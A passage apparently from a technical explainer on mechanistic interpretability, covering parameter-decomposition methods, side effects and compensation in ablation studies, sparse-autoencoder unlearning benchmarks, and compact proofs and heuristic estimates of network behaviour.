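The loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, and the last column shows that the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Most of what it learned after that point is missing from the selected pieces. The random scaling in the third row leaves part of every "unimportant" piece in place and gives a better loss, so together those pieces must contribute something useful.

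Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million entries gave the loss of a model trained with about 10% of the original compute. VPD did about as well while replacing almost an entire model, but that model was vastly smaller than GPT-4, so the comparison is rough.

### Small explanations and adversarial pruning

The explanation of a single prediction also depended heavily on the choice of ablation. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. The researchers searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts ">" when everything else is removed. They found a graph with 14 pieces, but it failed completely when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to keep. When they pruned against an adversary for the same prediction after "< u", they needed 162 pieces.

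The small graph still contains real parts of the mechanism. Removing one of its pieces from the original model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Much of the probability shifted to other closing symbols. So these pieces help the model choose the angle bracket over those symbols, but the graph leaves out most of what the prediction depends on. Drori's pruned circuits may have failed for the same reason.

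### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers compared VPD with transcoders on the same model by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once and measuring how much the loss rose. The units are hard to compare fairly because a cross-layer transcoder's feature can write to several layers, while VPD has separate pieces for each of a feed-forward layer's two matrices. The researchers therefore counted active units per module, per reconstructed layer output, and by the number of parameters in the active units. VPD raised the loss less at the same sparsity under all three counts.

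Part of this advantage came from the training objectives. VPD was trained to preserve the model's output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When the objectives were matched, VPD no longer did better in every comparison. The transcoders did worse when the evaluation differed from their training objective, and VPD was less affected. VPD's resistance to splitting features when given more capacity is stronger evidence in its favor, because that comparison measures how many units each method uses and doesn't depend on the loss.

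They also tested how coherent the pieces look to a reader. In an intruder test, a language model is given several texts on which a piece is active and one on which it isn't, and must pick the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. Pieces with an importance above 0.1 scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features of transcoders trained on the model's output. Including pieces with tiny importances lowered the scores a lot. Like other automated scores, this test doesn't show that the pieces match the model's mechanisms.

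### Cost and settings

SPD and VPD avoid APD's impossible memory requirements, but they still need a lot of memory and compute. With APD's full-size components, storing 10,000 of them for the 28 million decomposed weights would take 280 billion numbers. VPD's 38,912 rank-one pieces take about 121 million. The network that predicts their importances has around 540 million parameters, by my count from its published dimensions, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model did, but each step also includes several rounds of adversarial search.

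Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually still need adjusting for a new model, and say that the importance penalty, the learning rate and the adversary's learning rate take the most work. If the importance penalty is too strong, the decomposition collapses, and if it is too weak, too many pieces stay active. They recommend comparing runs by the adversary's success and the number of active pieces. On a toy network, one could also check whether the decomposition was correct.

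One way to reduce the computation needed is to decompose only the mechanisms that matter for chosen inputs, as Vigouroux and Sharkey do. Nobody has yet published a full decomposition of a model close in size to those people use. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will need larger importance networks and perhaps a more persistent adversary.

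## What else breaks when one mechanism is removed

Every method for splitting weights relies on ablation, and so do most claims about what a part of a network is for. Shared weights make ablation results harder to interpret. Removing one mechanism usually disturbs others, and the rest of the network may compensate, making a working part appear to do nothing.

### Deleting one AND

In the worked example with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 25 neurons carry the AND of features 1 and 2. Suppose a researcher wants to delete only this AND.

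The crudest way to remove the AND of features 1 and 2 is to set its 25 neurons to zero. Each of these neurons also takes input from about 50 other features, so it helps compute the ANDs of more than 1,300 other pairs. Few pairs share more than one of the 25 neurons, so about 31,600 other ANDs lose at least one neuron, or 6% of the total. Around 30,200 of them involve neither feature 1 nor feature 2. Nearly all of these lose one neuron out of 25, which lowers their read-off from 1 to 0.96. The other 1,400 involve one of the two features, so their groups of neurons overlap more with the deleted one. They lose 1.7 neurons on average, and about 14 of them lose five or more.

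Many researchers replace a neuron's output with its average instead of zero. That makes little difference here, because the average output is only about 0.11 when ten features are on.

Another option is to project out a direction. If $u$ is a direction of length 1, the projection replaces the activations $a$ with

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u.$$

For the AND of features 1 and 2, $u$ is 0.2 on each of the 25 neurons and 0 elsewhere, so the projection subtracts the group's average output from every neuron in it. If only features 1 and 2 are on, all 25 neurons drop from 1 to 0, as before. But if features 3 and 4 are on instead and their group shares one neuron with this one, this group's average is only 0.04. The shared neuron drops to 0.96, and the AND of 3 and 4 drops to 0.998.

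The researcher could also cut the 25 connections from feature 1 to these neurons, or leave the neurons alone and set the 25 read-off weights of this AND to zero. The table compares the four cuts when only the two features of the affected AND are on:

| What the researcher removes | Other ANDs that change | Typical loss in those |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 neurons | 31,600 | 4% |
| The direction of the AND | 31,600 | 0.2% |
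| Feature 1's connections to the 25 neurons | 720 | 7% |
| The AND's read-off weights | 0 | none |

Changing the read-off is the only cut with no side effects, but it also removes the least, because the neurons still compute the AND and anyone can recover it by attaching a new set of 25 weights. The precise cuts also require knowing which weights read the AND, which a researcher studying a trained network is still trying to find out.

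Projecting out directions shrinks the remaining features more when a network stores its features in fewer dimensions or when a researcher removes many directions at once. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, projecting out one feature leaves the other four on a single line. Two of them keep 90% of their squared length, and two keep only 35%. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, removing one direction removes about 0.1% of the squared length of a randomly oriented feature, but removing a hundred removes 13%.

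### Dictionary features and pieces of the weights

To switch off a dictionary feature, a researcher encodes the activations, sets the feature's strength to zero and decodes the result. The decoded vector lacks whatever the dictionary can't reconstruct, so the researcher should add the original reconstruction error back. Otherwise the test would mix the effect of the missing feature with the effect of replacing the activations by an imperfect copy. With the error restored, the change is

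$$a' = a - f_i\,d_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of the feature and $d_i$ its direction. Nothing changes on tokens where the feature is off, which makes this cut more selective than a projection. But any part of the mechanism that the dictionary failed to capture is in the error, and it goes back in with the rest.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used this procedure on features selected for tasks that a model has to work out from its prompt. Removing the selected features at the last token of the prompt lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and architecture. In 20 random trials, the researchers instead removed the same number of other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active. This lowered accuracy less, so the original drops weren't just the result of removing active features. However, some of the selected features recurred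 across tasks, and removing them for one task would probably harm the others.

The result of removing a feature also depends on which dictionary the researcher trained. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained dictionaries from different random starting points on vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. Li matched features that pointed in similar directions, then removed a feature and its match separately. Removing the match had nearly the same effect on the output as removing the original feature for only 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the encoder layer and the dictionary size.

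Subtracting a parameter component changes the weights for every input. If the component is $UV^\top$, removing it changes the layer's output by $-U(V \cdot x)$ on input $x$, which affects any input that overlaps with the reading direction $V$, even if the overlap is only interference. How much else breaks depends on whether the component is a whole mechanism. In the worked example, the weights that carry feature 1 into the neurons form one additive piece, and subtracting it destroys all 999 ANDs that involve feature 1.

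Bushnaq and Mendel's packed network is the favourable case because its weights are a sum of separate small networks. Subtracting one small network's weights removes it exactly, along with the noise its idle weights caused. Zeroing neurons is far worse. With 870,000 small networks packed into layers of 100,000 neurons, each small network has copies of its neurons on about 115 neurons per layer. Zeroing those 115 removes a copy of some neuron from roughly one in eight of the other networks.

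### How average loss hides the damage

Researchers often judge side effects by how much the average loss rises, but it can rise very little even when many computations are damaged. In the worked example, on random inputs with exactly two features on, the mean squared error in reading the one true AND is zero before the cut and 0.000125 after zeroing the 25 neurons. A layer that always outputs 0 would score 1. Less than 2% of the error after the cut comes from the AND that the researcher meant to delete. That AND is completely gone, but its two features are on together in only one input out of 499,500. Almost all of the rest comes from thousands of ANDs that each lose a little.

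If the next step only checks whether each read-off is above 0.5, the measurements don't show the side effects, because even the worst-hit ANDs lose only about six of their 25 neurons. But the losses add up with further deletions. The first few dozen deletions would appear to have no side effects. After 277 deletions, about one in 1,800 ANDs, the researcher would have zeroed half of the neurons, and the average read-off of the remaining ANDs would be down to 0.5.

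A weight edit on a real model shows a similar pattern. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues wanted to stop a language model from reciting its training data. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. The directions needed to recite a memorised passage have high curvature on that passage, but each passage has its own directions, so their curvature is low when averaged over a large dataset. Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of the feed-forward matrices in OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens, kept the components with the highest curvature and deleted the rest.

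The recitation test gave the model 64 tokens of training text and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The edit suppressed recitation of passages that had not been selected for removal, and did so much better than an earlier method that learns from a list of passages to forget. It also left the model with lower perplexity, a measure of average loss, than that method did. But the edited model was consistently worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory. It did not get worse overall at finding facts in a supplied text or at logical reasoning, and some reasoning scores rose.

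Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised directions that few inputs use. Their evidence is that the tasks whose activations relied most on the deleted directions also lost the most performance. An average over ordinary text gives such directions little weight, so it is a poor guide to how much damage removing them does.

### When the network makes up for the removal

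Ablation can also make a mechanism look less important than it is. The simplest cause is redundancy. For example, 25 neurons together compute an AND, but removing any one of them has little effect.

Error correction in later layers makes this worse. Suppose the next layer raises read-offs above 0.5 to 1 and lowers the others to 0, like the correction layers that Hänni and colleagues proposed. Deleting 12 of the 25 neurons leaves a read-off of 0.52, which the next layer restores to 1. Deleting a thirteenth leaves 0.48, which becomes 0. An experimenter who deleted neurons one after another would see no change until the thirteenth, and would wrongly attribute the whole effect to that neuron.

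In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found early evidence that a trained model corrects noise. They fed GPT-2 Small ten-token texts, took the activation vector at the last token early in the network, and rotated it towards random directions. The model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and they called this flat region an activation plateau. There was no plateau when they started from a random vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

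Their explanation is that a real activation has perhaps a hundred features on and thousands off. A random disturbance adds a little to many of the features that are off, and the network suppresses these small values. As a rough estimate for ablation, suppose the hundred features are equally strong and nearly perpendicular. Removing one turns the vector by only about 6 degrees, and turning it by 40 degrees would require removing about 41. Removing a single feature could therefore easily have no noticeable effect.

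This probably overstates the protection, since removing a feature isn't a random disturbance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found that candidate feature directions get less protection than mixtures of them. They also report that some directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as others, measured by the change in the model's predictions.

The plateaus don't prove that GPT-2 computes in superposition. A commenter on the report argued that a model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions would show them even without superposition. Heimersheim replied that the results still require some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that superposition requires. He had also reported that moving towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than moving in a random direction, but he became less confident in this after finding a better baseline.

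*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence for correction. It compares natural and artificial activations in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Natural vectors tend to get longer as they pass through the layers, while artificial ones often shrink at first and then, after further layers, grow at a rate closer to the natural one. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model moves them back towards regions it normally uses, called basins. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, one basin corresponds to refusing a request and another to complying, and pushing the activation into the refusal basin at a single token made the model refuse a harmless request. A small intervention may therefore fade and a slightly larger one may change the behaviour completely, so researchers learn more from testing several sizes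 of cut than from testing one.

Residual connections are another source of robustness. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that they let a model form many fairly short computational paths in parallel, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. If so, removing a path the model normally uses might have little effect because other paths can do the computation.

An ablation can also have an effect just because it produces activations that never normally occur. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that vectors built from dictionary features don't have plateaus like those around real activations. A researcher who replaces activations with such vectors may be observing how the model handles unfamiliar activations.

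### Editing a language model by hand

If parameter components match a model's mechanisms, it should be possible to change one without affecting the others. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on their decomposed 67-million-parameter model. In the third layer, they found six components that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed what one of these components writes so that the model would continue every emoticon with "o", making a surprised face.

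For a piece $UV^\top$, the edit replaces the writing direction $U$ with a multiple of $u_o$, the direction that raises the score of the token "o":

$$W' = W - \left(U + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right)V^\top.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The new writing direction is $-u_o$ because this piece's reading is negative on emoticons. The edit needs no retraining, and it made the model predict "o" after the start of an emoticon.

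To measure side effects, the researchers compared the edited model's predictions with the original's on the 20 tokens before and after each token where the piece matters, and on all tokens in the dataset where it doesn't. As a benchmark, they trained LoRA adapters to make the same change while keeping other predictions the same. An adapter trained on ten examples changed predictions on the nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but changed them more on the rest of the dataset. An adapter trained on 947 examples changed predictions less than the hand edit in both places.

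The edit worked, but ordinary training with enough examples was more precise. Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary and say they cherry-picked the example because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons alone. Some side effects may come from the layer between the edit and the output, which also reads what the piece writes, so the researchers suggest choosing a writing direction that avoids disturbing that layer. The side effects would presumably be larger for a mechanism without a piece of its own, but nobody has measured how much larger.

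### Removing knowledge

Researchers have tested ablation more extensively as a method of unlearning, which means making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stands in for hazardous knowledge. Most studies check for side effects with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

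In an early method, Farrell and colleagues looked for dictionary features that were often active on hazardous biology texts but rarely on harmless ones, and set each one to a negative value whenever it was active. This goes further than switching the feature off, because it pushes the activations in the opposite direction and disturbs every feature whose direction overlaps. Their method did worse than RMU, which retrains some of the model's weights instead. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changes the rule for when to intervene and reports keeping more of the harmless knowledge than either method.

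*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports that setting 10 to 20 features to negative values sharply lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, while MMLU accuracy stayed above 99%. Using 10 features sometimes removed too little, while using 30 with strong settings began to harm knowledge the researchers wanted to keep. Twenty worked best for both biology and cybersecurity, so the margin between too few features and too many was narrow.

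Whether a 99% score on MMLU shows that nothing else broke depends on how the score is calculated. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing dictionaries, uses four MMLU subjects unrelated to biology: US history, geography, college computer science and human aging. It counts only questions that the original model answers correctly regardless of the order of the choices. It then discards every setting that lowers MMLU accuracy below 99% and reports the lowest WMDP score among the rest.

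This is a sensible way to rank dictionaries, but a weak test for side effects. It leaves out harmless biology, where features for hazardous biology are most likely to overlap with other knowledge. It also leaves out anything the model had learned only weakly, and in the worked example, mechanisms near their cutoff fail first when they lose a few neurons. Merullo and colleagues found the damage because they tested arithmetic and factual recall separately.

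Another approach is to look for side effects without deciding in advance where they will be. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses sparse dictionaries to compare a model before and after unlearning, describes the features that changed, and uses them to predict which subjects the model will do worse on. The researchers grouped the features by subject before comparing them with the MMLU categories, to keep the benchmark from influencing the predictions. A dictionary can still miss the mechanism that broke.

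*CRISP* (2025) aims for a lasting change to the model instead of an intervention repeated every time it runs. It reports better results than earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, both in removing knowledge and in preserving general ability. But it doesn't guarantee complete removal. The paper says that information may persist in distributed form and leaves open whether an adversary could extract it.

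### What an auditor can conclude from an ablation

If removing one piece of a network damages a behaviour much more than removing comparable pieces does, the network needs that piece for the behaviour on the inputs tested, but the piece may not be there specifically for that behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their model closes an angle bracket. When they removed almost all of the active attention output pieces in the last layer, the probability of the correct token fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing one further piece essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this is because that piece sets the typical size of the activations, which nearly everything later depends on, and not because it has much to do with brackets.

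If removing a part changes nothing, the conclusion is weaker still. The part may do nothing, another part may have compensated for its loss, or the change may have been too small to leave the plateau. Removing suspected parts together can separate some of these cases. In the bracket study, removing either of the two feed-forward pieces that most directly promote the closing bracket lowered its probability. If either piece compensated for the loss of the other, removing both would lower the log-odds by more than the sum of the separate effects. If the effects only add, removing both should leave a probability of 0.048. The measured value was 0.046, so there is no sign of compensation.

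A test of sufficiency does the opposite, keeping the chosen parts and removing everything else. The result depends on how the researcher handles the rest, as the failures of pruned circuits showed. In the bracket study, removing the second layer's active attention output pieces at the final token from the full model cut the probability of the right token to 0.015. But when the researchers removed the same pieces after reducing the model to a graph of 158 pieces, the probability stayed at about 1.000. When an adversary chose which of the pieces outside the graph to keep, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result. An auditor who had tested only the reduced model would have concluded that the second layer's attention didn't matter.

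The hardest claim to support is that an ablation has removed a capability. A model may score low on multiple-choice questions after an edit because the knowledge is gone or because the edit blocks one route to it. In the worked example, zeroing all 25 neurons doesn't always remove the AND of features 1 and 2. If only those two features are on, the remaining neurons are inactive and the information is gone from the layer. But if feature 3 is also on, the AND of 1 and 3 and the AND of 2 and 3 are still readable, and together they imply that 1 and 2 are on. With ten features on, including 1 and 2, any of the other eight can take the place of feature 3.

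An auditor therefore has to look for the capability after the cut. They could train a new read-off on the remaining activations, search for prompts that bring the behaviour back, or measure how much retraining is needed to restore it. If the cut had only zeroed the AND's read-off weights, retraining would need to set just 25 numbers.

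## Why interference makes short proofs of network behaviour hard

An ablation shows what happens on the inputs tested. A proof could cover every input and settle whether the parts an explanation leaves out can do any harm. Researchers have proved such statements about very small networks, but shorter proofs guarantee less, and interference between features that share dimensions would make this tradeoff worse.

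### Proving that a network is accurate

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a network's accuracy, such as "this network answers at least 95% of inputs correctly". Each proof combines a procedure that computes a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to run the procedure on the network.

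The longest proof runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. The shortest proof does no computation and concludes that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. Bounds close to 0% are called vacuous.

Understanding a mechanism helps shorten a proof because one calculation can then cover many inputs. If a network ignores the order of its inputs, the proof doesn't need to check every order. But a trained network never ignores order completely, so the proof has to allow for the small effect that order still has. Gross and colleagues describe this as a pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained part of a network with whatever value does the most damage, rather than with zero or its average as an ordinary ablation does.

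### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks began from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks all use the same simple method. The last position attends to the four numbers, and each step up in size multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to, which is nearly always the largest number. The table of attention scores is close to rank one, since its largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest.

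Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The network has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Their cubic strategy shows that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. That leaves a few hundred thousand combinations to check. Shorter strategies don't check every combination of three numbers, and some also replace the attention table with its rank-one approximation.

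| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Rank-one attention table | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Cheapest bounds for the attention table and the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the full check and gives up less than five percentage points. After that, the bound falls quickly. (In networks this small the last few strategies take about the same number of operations, but their costs grow at different rates as the vocabulary and the network get bigger.)

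A proof loses accuracy when it separately finds the worst value of two parts of the output that depend on the same input number. It may treat that number as 60 in one part and 3 in the other, which can't happen on a real input. The averaging trick reduces this loss by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part into the other, so that only a small remainder is bounded separately. This doubles the proved accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

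Better explanations also give tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. Among proofs that use the rank-one approximation, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention table was closer to rank one.

### Errors without structure

The attention table is a product of four matrices, each made up of one strong pattern plus a small remainder that looks like noise. Bounding the four remainders separately takes fewer operations than multiplying the matrices out, but it can give a much looser bound. In one calculation from the conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the exact largest difference between two entries in the same row of the leftover error was about 1.8. Bounding it one matrix at a time gave about 97.

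Both numbers describe the same weights. The remainders mostly cancel when multiplied, but the quick-to-compute bound has to assume that each one lines up with the next in the worst way. Gross and colleagues found that this assumption made the accuracy bound trivial. They name such compounding, structureless errors as the main obstacle to short proofs, and speculate that there is often no short description of why the noise in a network doesn't build up.

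"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" does not show that superposition caused the noise in its networks, which have no neurons for features to share. Some overlap is unavoidable, because the networks represent 64 numbers in 32 dimensions. A network that computes in superposition would have far more overlap.

### Why superposition produces such errors

Suppose 100 features are active, and each adds an error of either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ to the reading of one other feature, whose full strength is 1. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up to 1, as large as the feature's full strength. If the signs are random, the typical total is $0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and the chance that the total reaches 0.5 in either direction is about one in 1.8 million.

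The network only needs the error to be small on typical inputs, but a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total error of 1.0. Sometimes this caution is justified. If the network stores thousands of features and any 100 of them can occur together, someone could pick 100 whose errors all have the same sign. The total error would then be large on that input, so no valid proof could show that it stays small on every input.

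A bound on average accuracy could still be true because such inputs are rare, but a proof has to show this. With 1,000 features there are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ ways to choose 100, so the proof can't check them one by one. If the theorem assumes that features switch on independently, the variance of the total error in a single reading can be calculated directly from the overlaps. A standard inequality then proves that the error reaches 0.5 on at most 4% of inputs, and sharper inequalities give much lower limits.

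The shortcut requires computing the overlap of every pair of features, which is the multiplication that short proofs are meant to avoid. It also stops working after the first layer, because the same active features cause the errors in many different readings, so those errors aren't independent when the next layer adds them together.

To see how the gap grows with depth, suppose that every layer reads the 100 active features and passes the readings on, errors included. If the error so far is at most $e$, each active feature has strength at most $1 + e$, so the next layer's worst case is

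$$e + 100 \times 0.01 \times (1 + e) = 1 + 2e.$$

If the signs are random, the squares of the errors add up, and the typical squared error grows from $v$ to $v + 0.01(1 + v)$.

| Layers | Worst case | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.32 |

After ten layers the typical error is still a third of the signal, while the bound is a thousand times the signal. A valid bound would be even larger, because with a possible error of 1.0 we can't rule out inactive features turning on, so their errors would have to be counted too.

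Error correction between layers would help the network, but we can use it in a proof only if we first show that errors stay below the cutoff, which we can't do when the worst-case error is 1.0. Hänni and colleagues have proofs for their hand-built networks, but they chose the weights with the proofs in mind.

A short proof that bounds interference without checking the signs of the overlaps requires a much wider network. Random directions in 10,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.01. To keep the sum of 100 overlaps below 0.25 even when all the signs agree, they would have to overlap by 0.0025, which takes about 160,000 dimensions. Nothing in training favours using sixteen times the width for a guarantee that the loss doesn't measure. The estimates of how many small networks fit into a large one also rely on random signs, so most of those packed networks would have no short proof of this kind.

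### Networks with neurons

Two groups extended the method to networks with a layer of ReLU neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but had checked the step between them by running every input.

Each neuron responds to the sum $a + b$ as a wave with a particular frequency and a particular phase $\phi$, which says where the wave starts. Its effect on the score of each possible answer $c$ is another wave, with twice the phase. Adding up the neurons of one frequency $k$ is then like adding the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, one per neuron, to approximate the integral

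$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

This gives a short proof because the part of the curve that matters never has a slope steeper than 2. The error of each rectangle therefore depends only on its position and width, which come from the weights. One sum over the neurons bounds the error for all values of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

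The bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency. A bound below 1 is informative, but the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. Yip and colleagues explain that the errors partly cancel where some rectangles overlap and their neighbours leave a gap, but they know no efficient way to calculate how much. The bound therefore adds up errors that partly offset one another, as in the example with 100 features. The bound was this loose even though nearly every neuron served one main frequency, so there was little sharing between mechanisms.

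Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained much tighter bounds. Their networks learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and the network has to output the one that results from doing two of them in turn. The proof goes as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network that follows it exactly.
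2. Calculate by how much the correct answer beats every other answer in the copy. The copy is so symmetrical that one input is enough to find this margin for all 14,400 pairs.
3. Bound how far the real network's outputs can be from the copy's.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that distance. The real network must be right on all of them.

Noise enters only once, in the third step, and can't grow afterward because the network has a single hidden layer. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

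The bound was 0% for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these didn't follow the explanation, and some lacked neurons that the mechanism needs. An older explanation of the same networks gave a bound of 0% every time. Ablation-style experiments had not exposed the older explanation's gaps, and they gave similar results on a network where that explanation can't hold. Trying to write the proof was therefore a more demanding test than the experiments.

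### From dictionaries to proofs

These proofs took an expert's analysis of each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose entries each describe the activations of many layers at once. The proof follows the dictionary's reconstruction through the network. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error at one layer, the error at the next is at most

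$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and $\delta_l$ is the new error from predicting the layer's output with the dictionary. Where $K_l$ is above 1, old errors multiply from layer to layer, as in the worst-case column of the table.

Part of $\delta_l$ comes from neurons that several features drive together. The simplest proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the rest as error. In a 33-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total feature input to an average neuron. The proof adds the other 70% to the bound at full size, with no cancellation.

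Training the crosscoder with an added penalty that pushes each neuron's input to concentrate in one feature raised the share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to about 80% with a 20% increase. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Stronger penalties made the full reconstruction worse. The language model doesn't change, so a dictionary that suits the proof better may describe the model less well.

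Even so, the bounds are informative only within a single feed-forward layer and remain vacuous for the whole model. The researchers present the measure of interaction between features as their main result.

### Estimates that presume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, thinks that proofs will never work for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to account for every way in which parts of the network might interact, including accidental ones, and it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because nobody has found a pattern in them, but nobody has proved it.

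ARC proposes reasoning about networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation assumes that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. It gives a best guess instead of a bound, and the guess changes when someone finds more structure. For the 100 errors above, it would estimate a total of 0, give or take 0.1.

ARC tested this on the networks that find the largest of four numbers, using estimates that roughly follow the cubic proof but approximate the error terms instead of bounding them. These estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

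However, the guess is not guaranteed to be accurate. If 75 of the 100 errors are positive instead of about 50, the total is 0.5, and an estimator that doesn't account for the imbalance is wrong by five times its stated uncertainty. The toy networks of Olah and colleagues suggest that training could leave such imbalances among features that never occur together. On an unusual input that combined those features, the errors might be far from random.

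People can also mislead an estimator by choosing which facts to reveal. In the running example, someone who reveals only the 50 positive errors moves the estimate from 0 to 0.5, and it returns to 0 only when someone reveals the other 50. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which first set out the approach, gives examples in which such cherry-picking keeps estimates from settling on reasonable values. It also notes that no formal framework for this kind of reasoning exists.

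In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) propose that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that further arguments will raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher. The paper gives two formal versions of this principle and shows obstacles to building an accurate estimator for two particular problems.

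ARC also needed a way to tell good explanations from bad ones, and proposed counting surprise in bits. The total is the surprise of the coincidences the explanation relies on, plus the surprise that remains in the behaviour once the explanation is known. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR, which is usually TRUE, lowers it to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other fully explains the output, so the total falls to the 23 bits needed to describe that pattern.

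### Beating random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. ARC's working conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that if one can estimate a quantity by running a network on random inputs, one can estimate it at least as well from the network's structure with the same amount of computation.

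ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the clearest success so far. The task is to estimate the average output of a fully connected network with random weights over random inputs. The algorithm passes an approximate description of the distribution of activations from layer to layer, without running the network. To reach a given error, it needs computation that grows in proportion to the network's width, while sampling needs computation that grows with the square of the width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations, though it often took longer to run because the code had not been optimised. It can also estimate the probability of rare outputs, which sampling tends to miss.

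The theorem behind this concerns the average over random weights, so it does not guarantee anything about any one network. Random weights are also the most favourable case, because they contain no hidden structure and the presumption of independence is nearly correct. The algorithm starts by treating activations as normally distributed and tracks the simplest departures from that. In a trained network, complex departures can matter much more, and ARC expects that the algorithm would need some kind of advice about which departures to track, updated at each training step. *Competing with sampling* mentions progress on trained two-layer networks, but ARC has no such method for a trained language model. ARC's executive director calls the research agenda an ambitious bet in *Returning to ARC*.

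### What an auditor could do with each

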